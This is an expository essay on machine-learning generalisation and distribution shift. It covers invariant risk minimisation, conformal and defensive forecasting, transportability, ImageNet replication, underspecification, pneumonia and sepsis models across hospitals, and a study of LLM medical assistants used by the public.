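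Sometimes a predictor sees the result only for the option it chose. A hospital that installs one classifier won't learn how the other nine would have done unless it runs them too. Schurz discusses Ortner's work on this problem, in which the strategy has to give every option some weight regardless of its record, and the guarantee is somewhat weaker. In a hospital, this could mean occasionally relying on a model with a poor record for a real patient. The hospital can avoid this by running all ten models in the background and comparing their answers with later diagnoses. Ortner also studies algorithms that adapt to the difficulty of the problem and come close to the best possible performance in several settings, so a hospital in a stable environment does not always have to use a cautious method designed for the worst case.

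### Black holes and past climates

Meta-induction cannot be used if the outcome never becomes available, as with distant objects such as black holes and with past climates.

Astronomers image a black hole by combining data from several widely separated radio telescopes, which together can resolve details that no single telescope could. Many different images fit the combined data equally well. One program, CHIRP, narrows the choice using a statistical model of what small patches of an image usually look like. Its makers first train the model on simulated images or ordinary photographs. The program then divides the unknown image into patches and searches for an image that agrees with the telescope data and whose patches are all likely according to the model.

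Scientists who reconstruct ancient climates face a similar problem, because many possible climates could have left the same traces. They narrow down the possibilities by assuming that geological processes worked in the past as they do now.

In both cases, people can score a method only on simulated or present-day data. Spelda and Stritecky concede that this changes the contract, which no longer rests on a record of success in the target environment, and that the method is optimal only relative to what people can observe now. They add that this does not affect the optimality of meta-induction itself.

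That is correct, but it helps the argument very little. A thousand simulated black holes provide a thousand rounds of evidence about simulations and none about real black holes. Applying that evidence to real black holes requires another uniformity judgement, which the appeal to optimality was supposed to replace. Better support would have to come from background knowledge of the kind Norton describes, such as the physics of radio waves. Scientists can also check how much the training images matter by training models on very different kinds of images. If all the models reconstruct the same ring from the telescope data, the ring probably comes from the data, but if each model produces something that resembles its own training images, it probably doesn't.

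Late outcomes are less of a problem than missing ones. Spelda and Stritecky accept that delays can increase short-run regret, because people must rely on substitute data in the meantime, but the long-run guarantee still holds if the results eventually come in.

### Online methods with other guarantees

Statisticians have developed practical methods that, like meta-induction, correct themselves after each outcome and work without assumptions about where the cases come from. Some of them control an error rate directly, which meta-induction doesn't do.

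Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed one in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The system returns a list of possible diagnoses for each patient, and the hospital chooses how often the right one may be missing, say 10% of the time. A setting a controls the length of the lists. At 0 or below, the system lists every diagnosis, and at 1 or above it lists none. After each case the system updates the setting:

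new a = old a + γ · (0.10 − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the list left out the right diagnosis and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.045, which makes the next lists longer, and a success raises it by 0.005.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T cases, a changes by 0.05 times the difference between 0.10·T and the number of misses. But a can't go far below 0, because a complete list never misses, or far above 1, because an empty list always misses. If a starts at 0.10, it can change by at most 0.95, so the share of misses differs from 10% by at most 19/T. After 1,000 patients, the difference is at most 1.9 percentage points, however the scanners changed in the meantime.

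This guarantee addresses a question that optimality leaves open: whether the error rate will stay near a level the hospital has chosen. But the lists can be useless, since a system that used no patient data could meet the requirement by listing every diagnosis for 90% of patients and none for the rest. The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so the system could miss far more than 10% of pneumonias if its error rate on healthy patients were low enough to offset them.

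Defensive forecasting extends this idea, deriving predictions by correcting past mistakes instead of by modelling what will happen next. The tutorial *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) uses this approach to derive algorithms for several tasks, including conformal prediction and combining expert advice, which meta-induction also does.

A simple forecaster shows both the power and the weakness of the approach. Suppose a hospital wants its average forecast of pneumonia to match the share of patients who have it. The forecaster keeps a running total of outcomes minus forecasts. If the total is positive, its forecasts have been too low, so it forecasts 1 for the next patient. If the total is negative, it forecasts 0. Each outcome then moves the total back towards zero or leaves it unchanged, so the total always stays between -1 and 1. After 100 patients, the average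 forecast is within one percentage point of the true share, for any sequence of patients.

This forecaster doesn't use the X-rays at all. To get useful forecasts, the hospital has to require more, for example that the errors also cancel out among patients with a cloudy patch, among those without one, and among images from portable machines. The forecasts then have to depend on these features. Someone who knows about pneumonia and scanners must decide which groups to include, and the guarantee doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of.

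## Does learning from several environments make the inference safer?

In X-rays from a single hospital, a cloudy patch and a scanner mark look like the same kind of evidence because both tend to appear with pneumonia. X-rays from several hospitals could distinguish them if the mark predicts pneumonia well in some hospitals and badly in others, while the patch predicts it equally well everywhere. Engineers usually discard this information by pooling and shuffling the data before training. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed keeping the sources apart and training the model to use only features that relate to the label in the same way in every source.

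The opening example is a program that tells cows from camels. Suppose 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, and 90% of those from another do. The link between cows and grass is strong, but it differs between the countries, which suggests that a program relying on it may fail on a picture of a cow at the beach.

### What people have to assume

Suppose engineers have X-rays from five hospitals and want to install a pneumonia classifier at a sixth. If they use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), they train on the pooled data and have to assume that the sixth hospital's X-rays come from the same distribution as the pool. If they use invariant risk minimisation (IRM), they can allow for different patients, scanners and staff at the sixth hospital, and only have to assume that the features that predicted pneumonia in the same way at all five hospitals will do so at the sixth.

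Spelda and Stritecky describe the first assumption as a prediction about the next environment and the second as a generalisation about many environments. The generalisation is the stronger claim, but it also has more evidence to support it, because the engineers have seen what changed between five hospitals and what didn't.

### The objective

IRM treats a model as two steps. A function Φ turns the input into features, and a function w turns the features into an answer. With Rᵉ for the expected error in environment e, the objective is

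minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: for every training environment e, no other w gives a lower Rᵉ with the same Φ

The sum is the ordinary ERM objective with each environment weighted equally, and the constraint is new. It requires that if each hospital kept the features fixed and fitted the final step to its own patients, one w would be best for all of them. For the usual measures of error, this means that X-rays with the same features have the same average label at every hospital. A model that ignores the image can satisfy the constraint if pneumonia is equally common everywhere, so minimising the error is also needed to rule out such models.

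This problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, because checking the constraint means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the whole model, and w is a number that multiplies its output. The derivative measures whether the error in environment e would fall if all the model's answers were slightly more or less confident. If the derivative is zero in every environment, such a change would not reduce the error in any of them. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises nonzero derivatives.

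### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, which they altered so that colour was a tempting shortcut:

1. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 another.
2. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time.
3. They coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of cases in the first training environment and 90% in the second. In the test environment they reversed the relation, so it matched in only 10%.

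| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

A rule that predicts from colour alone is right 85% of the time on the pooled training data and 10% of the time in the test environment, and ERM's accuracies were close to these. Its training accuracy was above 85%, probably because it also memorised some images. Anyone who compared the two models on held-out digits from the training environments would have chosen ERM.

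We can check how the penalty detects the shortcut by comparing two simple models. One follows the colour and is always 85% confident, and the other follows the shape and is always 75% confident. With logarithmic loss, the derivative is ln(c/(1−c)) · (c − r), where c is the model's confidence and r is the share of its answers that are correct.

- For the colour model it is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. The first environment would benefit from less confidence and the second from more.
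- For the shape model it is zero in both, because the shape is right 75% of the time in each.

The colour model's total loss over the two environments is 0.85 and the shape model's is 1.12, so ERM selects the colour model. The colour model's squared derivatives add up to 0.015. When λ is above about 19, the penalty outweighs the difference in loss, and the shape model has the lower objective.

IRM's advantage over ERM depends on how λ is chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, repeated the coloured-digits experiment with each of the three environments held out in turn. When they chose the settings by accuracy on held-out cases from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% and ERM 52.0%, because the shortcut raises accuracy on those cases too. IRM had a large advantage, 70.2% against 58.5%, only when they chose the settings by accuracy in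 the test environment, which a hospital buying a classifier for a new site can't do.

### How many environments are enough?

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model of the world with two kinds of features. Invariant features relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while environmental features relate to it differently from one environment to another. They found that if the features combine linearly and data are unlimited, IRM is sure to recover the invariant features only when there are more training environments than environmental features.

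For example, suppose two irrelevant cues, the brightness of the image's border and the size of a printed caption, have the same spread at every hospital but differ between sick and healthy patients as follows.

| Hospital | Difference in border brightness | Difference in caption size | Difference in their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With only the first two hospitals, each cue varies but their sum looks perfectly stable. The sum also improves the predictions, so IRM will use it. Adding the third hospital shows that the stability was a coincidence, and no other weighting of the two cues gives the same difference at all three. An X-ray could easily have hundreds of such cues, and a developer rarely has data from that many hospitals.

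For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a worse example. Their model uses only invariant features on cases typical of the training environments and behaves like an ERM model on all others. It incurs almost no penalty because those other cases are very rare in training. But in a sufficiently different environment, nearly all cases are of this other kind, and the model is almost always wrong if the environmental cues have reversed. The proof shows that the objective fails to exclude a bad model, not that ordinary training would find one. Still, it undermines the main reason for using IRM, since ERM can also be expected to do reasonably well when the new environment resembles the old ones.

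Another weakness of IRMv1 is that it checks only whether rescaling the answers would help. In 2021, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reported that IRMv1 can miss natural invariances even in problems very close to the original examples, and can then do worse than ERM in new environments.

### The benchmark record

Researchers in domain generalisation train models on several environments and test them on one the models haven't seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that researchers had been comparing methods under different conditions, so they built DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks to compare empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with eight specialised methods, including invariant risk minimisation (IRM). No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. When settings were chosen using data from the training environments,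 ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and the best method 67.2%.

ERM did well partly because they gave it a larger network and strong data augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, such as cropping them or altering colours. They describe augmentation as a way of removing features, since a model can't rely on a colour that keeps changing. An engineer who suspects the model relies on the scanner mark could likewise crop the corners of the X-rays.

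These results are weaker evidence against IRM than they seem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in all the datasets except the coloured digits, changing the environment changes the images but probably not which label belongs to a given image. For example, a drawing and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". IRM was designed for shortcuts whose relation to the label changes between environments, and most DomainBed datasets contain few of these because of how they were built.

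Newer methods have made modest gains. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracies on PACS of 83.8% for ERM, 81.1% for IRM and 86.4% for a newer method, SAGM. Another method, DynMoE, averages 85.2% and beats ERM on paintings, cartoons and photographs, but it scores 71.7% on sketches, compared with ERM's 77.1%. Someone who needed to classify sketches would therefore have done better with ERM, despite its lower average.

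The gains also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of about 2 to 4 points on three DomainBed datasets when most of the network stays fixed. In a test on the PACS photographs where the whole network was trained, the new method scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. According to the paper, the network had already learned from similar photographs, which left little room for improvement.

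*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with showing that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that five of the main datasets have only four or six environments each, a problem that better methods won't fix. That is too few to compare how methods perform in their worst environments, which may matter more to a hospital than average performance.

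### Drawing what may differ

IRM is designed to find stable relations from data. In the 2010s, the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a different approach, the theory of transportability. Its users first state which relations may differ between two sites, then use the theory to work out which results carry over.

People use a diagram to show which mechanisms may differ between the sites. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A marker points at every variable whose mechanism may differ. Leaving a variable unmarked makes the strong assumption that whatever produces it works the same way at both sites.

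In the X-ray example, an arrow runs from pneumonia to the cloudy patch, because the disease causes it, and another runs from pneumonia to the scanner mark, because staff send the sickest patients to one scanner. Pneumonia has a marker because it may be more common at one hospital. The scanner mark also has a marker, because staff at the two hospitals may assign patients to scanners differently. The patch has no marker, on the assumption that diseased lungs look the same at both hospitals.

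It follows that the probability of a patch given pneumonia carries over to the regional hospital and the probability of a mark given pneumonia doesn't. Suppose the patch appears on 85% of X-rays from sick patients and 15% of those from healthy ones, and write π for the share of the regional hospital's patients who have pneumonia. A patient there whose X-ray shows a patch has pneumonia with probability

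0.85π / (0.85π + 0.15(1 − π))

At the city hospital, where half of the patients are sick, a patient whose X-ray shows a patch has an 85% chance of being sick. If the share of sick patients, π, is 10% at the regional hospital, the chance there is 39%. The regional hospital can find π without labels. If 22% of its X-rays show a patch, then 0.15 + 0.70π = 0.22, so π is 10%. Unlabelled X-rays cannot establish the classifier's accuracy without an assumption about what changes between the hospitals, and the diagram shows that assumption clearly enough for a radiologist to dispute it.

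The example also shows that whether IRM keeps the right features can depend on how the hospital produced its labels. A patch means an 85% chance of pneumonia at one hospital and 39% at the other, so IRM would treat it as an unstable feature, even though it is a real sign of the disease. In Arjovsky and colleagues' theory, an invariant model uses only direct causes of the label, and the patch is an effect of pneumonia. But if the label is a radiologist's reading of the image, the patch is one of its causes, and its relation to the label should hold wherever radiologists read images by the same rules. Arjovsky and colleagues make a similar distinction between predicting people's annotations and predicting a tumour biopsy from an X-ray.

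Pearl and Bareinboim were mainly interested in carrying over the results of experiments. In the simplest case, where the sites differ only in some measured characteristic z, such as age, the formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here do(x) means that someone sets x deliberately, as in a randomised trial. The star marks the new site. Suppose a trial at the city hospital finds that reading X-rays with the classifier's help reduces missed pneumonias by 2 points in patients under 65 and by 6 points in older patients. If 25% of the city hospital's patients are older, the average benefit there is 3 points. If 50% of the regional hospital's patients are older, the expected benefit there is 4 points.

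Bareinboim and Pearl proved that their procedure finds a formula whenever the diagram and the available data determine the answer for the new site. When the procedure fails, no formula exists, because two possible worlds fit the diagram and all the data but give different answers there. The hospital with the mark-reading classifier is in this position.

### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue in *Beyond generalization* that calling a classifier "robust" means little until people say what stays stable and under which changes. They define robustness as the relative stability of a robustness target under relevant interventions on a robustness modifier. A usable claim also specifies a domain, which is the range of changes it covers, and a tolerance, which is how much the target may move.

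For example, a vendor could claim that accuracy stays within 3 points of 92% as the share of elderly patients ranges from 20% to 50%. Accuracy is the target, the age mix is the modifier, 20% to 50% is the domain, and 3 points is the tolerance. The claim is causal because it concerns what would happen if the age mix changed. The mark-reading classifier might satisfy this claim and still fail when staff change how they assign scanners, but a buyer can see that the claim doesn't cover scanners.

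### Inside the observed variation

Spelda and Stritecky argue that a model trained with IRM can be trusted at a new site only if the relation between inputs and labels there stays within the variation already observed. This condition is more demanding than it may seem. If the old hospitals and the new one are exchangeable on some measurable characteristic, such as the share of patients who go to the scanner that leaves the mark, each hospital is equally likely to have the highest value and equally likely to have the lowest. With k old hospitals, the chance that the new one falls outside their range is therefore 2/(k + 1).

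| Old hospitals | Chance that the new one is outside the range on one characteristic | Chance on at least one of ten independent characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 98% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |
| 39 | 5% | 40% |

A value outside the range may do no harm, since the characteristic may not affect the classifier. But exchangeability is doubtful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that hospitals share funders and service providers. If all five training hospitals belong to one group that assigns scanners by a single rule, the mark will predict pneumonia equally well in each, and IRM will keep it as a predictor.

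Arjovsky and colleagues claim that invariance can support inference further than this. In a simple linear example, they train on two levels of noise and get a rule that works at every level, because it uses only the cause of the outcome. This result depends on the relation staying linear outside the observed data. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that regions without data contain no information, so any guarantee there needs extra assumptions. The quality of those assumptions matters. They report that AI weather models do less well than physical models on record-breaking weather, which is more extreme than any past example. The physical models presumably do better because they include equations for how the atmosphere works.

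### Do causes escape Hume?

Arjovsky and colleagues expect the relations that IRM finds to last because they are causal. Spelda and Stritecky reply that this does not justify the generalisation. Hume argued that people learn about causes only from experience, so the belief that a cause will keep having the same effect is itself an induction, and using it to justify induction is circular.

Defenders of the causal approach can accept all of this. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people can test whether a relation is the same across environments, though they don't prove that nature is uniform. They add that science has often advanced this way. One law covered both a falling apple and the planets, which was a good reason to expect it to hold more widely. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the assumption behind each method untestable and say that only time can tell whether it was a good choice.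 They compare it to Newton's theory of gravitation, which nobody can prove but which, they say, has so far resisted falsification. Newton's theory also shows how such an assumption can fail, because it held almost everywhere astronomers looked but turned out to be slightly wrong about the orbit of Mercury, close to the Sun.

Spelda and Stritecky are right that the inference to the next environment remains an induction, but this, like their general charge of circularity, applies to careful and careless claims alike. A diagram helps tell them apart, because each variable without a marker stands for a claim that someone can check, sometimes by phoning the X-ray department. But the diagram can still omit a difference that nobody thought to include. If nobody has noticed the scanner mark, for example, it will have no marker, and anyone applying the theory will then approve a transfer that fails.

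## How well have test scores carried over to use?

A hospital can't work out from theory how much harm an unnoticed difference between testing and use usually does. Researchers have tried to measure this by testing finished models on cases from new sources. In some of these studies only the inputs changed, while in others the labels, the users or the surrounding work also changed.

### New photographs for old benchmarks

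The mildest change is a second test set built the same way as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built one each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and gave labellers the original instructions. They then tested published models on the new images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

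Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Older method on CIFAR-10 (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| AlexNet, an early neural network, on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

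Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two measured errors into three parts:

R̂_old − R̂_new = (R̂_old − R_old) + (R_old − R_new) + (R_new − R̂_new)

Chance in drawing the 10,000 new images accounts for about one point at most, so it can't explain a drop of eleven points. Overfitting through repeated use of the old test set should have hurt later models most, but they lost less than earlier ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one.

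That leaves the middle part, a difference between the two distributions. Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so the new test set was probably only slightly harder. This should worry anyone who relies on two hospitals having similar procedures. The researchers had good documentation and were trying to reproduce the old distribution, but they still missed by about ten times the margin of error.

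### Accuracy on the line

Better models also stay better under many larger changes in the data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to modern networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same source as its training data against its accuracy on data from a different source. In most cases the points lay close to a line.

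| Source | Target | Share of variation in target scores that the line explains | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a re-collected version | 99.7% | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | the re-collected version | 99.6% | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 98.4% | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras at new locations, pretrained models | 88.1% | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras | cameras at new locations, models trained from scratch | 53.6% | 63 |

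The fit is this good only on the probit scale, a stretched scale that converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. For example, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Suppose every model loses half a unit when it moves to a new place. A model that scored 84% then falls to 69%, and one that scored 98% falls to 93%. The better model therefore loses fewer percentage points, as in the ImageNet results.

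The line relating city scores to regional accuracy is of limited use to the regional hospital, because someone has to find out where it lies. If researchers have already scored ten other classifiers on labelled regional X-rays, the hospital can fit the line to those ten and use it to estimate the likely accuracy of an eleventh from its city score. Without regional labels, the hospital can only guess that the classifier that did best in the city will also do best in the region, which is some help in choosing between two products.

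Sometimes even the ranking of models doesn't carry over to new data. Miller and colleagues found their clearest exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread. They tested models on images from a hospital that was absent from the training data and that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on data from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each design's results over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, but making heavy random changes to the training images reduced it considerably.

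Wrong labels can reverse the relation between source and target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments with coloured digits and satellite images in which a misleading feature was correlated with the label in the training data. Source and target accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, the models that did better on the source did worse on the target. In the satellite experiment, the reversal disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the model had fitted every wrong label. Chest X-rays also have doubtful labels and misleading features, so it would be unwise to assume that models that read them more accurately on the source will always do so on the target.

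As with other models, language models that score better on familiar data seem likely to do better on unfamiliar data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) starts from this observation and treats it as a complication, because the same models may do well on two shifted test sets simply by being more capable in general. Similar results on the two sets are therefore weak evidence of robustness to any particular shift.

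### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes test scores can't help us choose between models because the models all have the same score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about equally good held-out scores. Suppose the scanner mark and the cloudy patch predicted pneumonia equally well at the city hospital. A model that relied on the mark would get the same score as one that relied on the patch, and which model the hospital got could depend on chance during training.

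To look for such accidents, they trained the same model repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Fifty copies of one ImageNet network had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary images, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little or no indication of how well it would do on the pixelated ones compared with the other copies.

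D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, in photographs of the retina. They made ten copies that differed only in the seed for the last stage of training, then tested them on 3,712 standard images and on 287 images from a type of camera that the training data didn't include. The copies' AUCs varied more on the new camera, and a statistical test that allowed for the smaller sample gave a 0.7% probability of so large a difference arising by chance. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were about equally trustworthy on each of the four familiar cameras, but differed markedly in trustworthiness on the new one. There is fairly good evidence that the effect exists, but its size is uncertain because only 287 images came from the new camera.

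Cameras matter because people want to use these models where eye doctors are scarce. D'Amour and colleagues, citing a 2020 study by Beede and colleagues of Google's retinopathy screening in Thai clinics, say that such a system must work with different cameras and in different clinical settings to be usable. Models for eye disease have sometimes performed well at new hospitals. In a large study by Ting and colleagues, cited by Zech and colleagues, the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospital systems. However, agreement with human experts ranged from 65.8% to 91.2%, so a high AUC at every site did not mean that the diagnoses were equally good.

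Underspecification differs from an ordinary shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought were cancerous. Using the ink raised the test score because it helped predict the label, so we should expect every well-trained copy of the network to use it. An underspecified training procedure instead produces copies that have different faults but score about equally well on the held-out test.

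The faults can be social as well as technical. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 copies of a language model on working out whom a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each copy's association of professions with women followed American employment statistics, and found correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. An employer that chose among these copies by accuracy would learn almost nothing about how much each one relied on stereotypes.

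These findings are compatible with accuracy on the line because the two studies compared models with different gaps in score. Miller and colleagues compared models whose source scores were often tens of points apart, and a gap that large usually persists in a new setting. D'Amour and colleagues compared models within a fraction of a point of each other, a gap too small to predict much about which would do better elsewhere. Buyers are usually in the second situation because shortlisted products tend to have similar scores.

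If many models have equally good test scores and some are sturdier than others, engineers can look for a sturdy one without giving up accuracy on the source. To find it, they need a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness, such as poor performance on images from a new camera. The hospital's evidence, however, concerns only one trained model. If the vendor retrains it with the same data and gets the same score, the hospital can't assume that the new copy will behave like the old one on the hospital's scanners.

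### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues compared a pneumonia model's score on new patients from the hospitals it was trained on with its score at other hospitals. The outside score was clearly lower in three of five comparisons. Patients, equipment and labelling methods all differed between the hospitals, but no doctor used the model's answers, so users and workflow could not have affected the scores.

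A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together achieved an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two sources combined, but 0.815 at Indiana. The 0.931 is strange because the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone.

AUC measures how often a program ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without came from the NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would therefore rank most such pairs correctly.

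1. In 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. The program ranks these correctly.
2. In about 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital. The program can't separate them, so they count as half right.
3. In the remaining 2%, the program gets the order wrong.

The total is 0.73 + 0.125, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they tried such a program on their test set. A model that could tell the hospitals apart would therefore have a large advantage, and they showed that a network could do this almost perfectly, identifying 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images.

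The researchers then tested whether networks rely on the difference in pneumonia rates between hospitals. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well at Indiana as on its own test set. When it was roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the score on the model's own test set rose and the Indiana score fell. This experiment is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers changed only one thing.

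The advice to train on several hospitals carries a risk. If two hospitals have very different rates of pneumonia, a model trained on both can learn to recognise the hospital, which will raise its score on a test set drawn from the same two. Engineers can check for this with little extra work by scoring the model on each hospital separately. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* reports that chest X-ray algorithms published since 2018, many of them for COVID-19, still often did poorly on data that differed from their training data.

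### The sepsis model that improved

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that warns staff which patients are likely to develop it. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model. Several research groups, including one that Wong led in 2021, then tested it on their own patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in such tests. Ranking patients at random would give an AUC of about 0.5, so the model's worst result was below chance.

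*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions several possible reasons. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors usually prescribe antibiotics once they already suspect an infection. Epic had also tested the model against labels that didn't follow clinical criteria. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes as trained locally on a standard clinical definition of sepsis.

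Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems while staff were using it. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites of its own.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Alert level that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
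| Flagged visits that did have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This is a success by AUC. Two sites scored above Epic's range, one fell within it, and Michigan was just below it. The new version also beat the old one at all four sites. But each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the training data included patients from the site where the model was tested. The study is therefore better evidence for local tuning than for moving a finished model to a new site. Epic also changed the type of model and the labels, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the tuning contributed.

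The other rows show what an AUC leaves out. Michigan had to set its alert level at 14 to catch 60% of cases, so a Michigan hospital that copied MetroHealth's level of 35 would have caught fewer. At 14, the model would flag about 25 of the 41 sepsis cases in every 1,000 visits and raise false alarms on about 163 other visits. MetroHealth had the best AUC but a smaller share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

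The score also depends on what counts as one case. The model produces a new prediction every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately over the whole stay, the AUCs fell to between 0.72 and 0.83 for the same patients. Following Epic's advice, they also left out sepsis cases that began in the first hour before a blood count was available, which made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases. A hospital comparing its results with a published AUC has to check such choices first, or it may mistake a difference in counting for a failure of the model.

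The problem extends beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic models, including ones that predict readmission and missed appointments. The AUCs were generally lower than Epic's own figures and varied widely between hospitals.

### Models alone and models with people

All of these studies scored the model's output. A patient benefits only if someone responds sensibly to that output, and a poor response can reduce the benefit more than a change of scanner does.

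In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 people in Britain read short medical scenarios and imagined having the symptoms at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned either to consult one of three large language models (LLMs), programs that answer in ordinary text, or to use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

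When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than people without a model, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a model. The scenarios and correct answers were the same throughout, and only the way of getting from the scenario to an answer differed.

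Bean and colleagues used the conversations to find out where the information went missing.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

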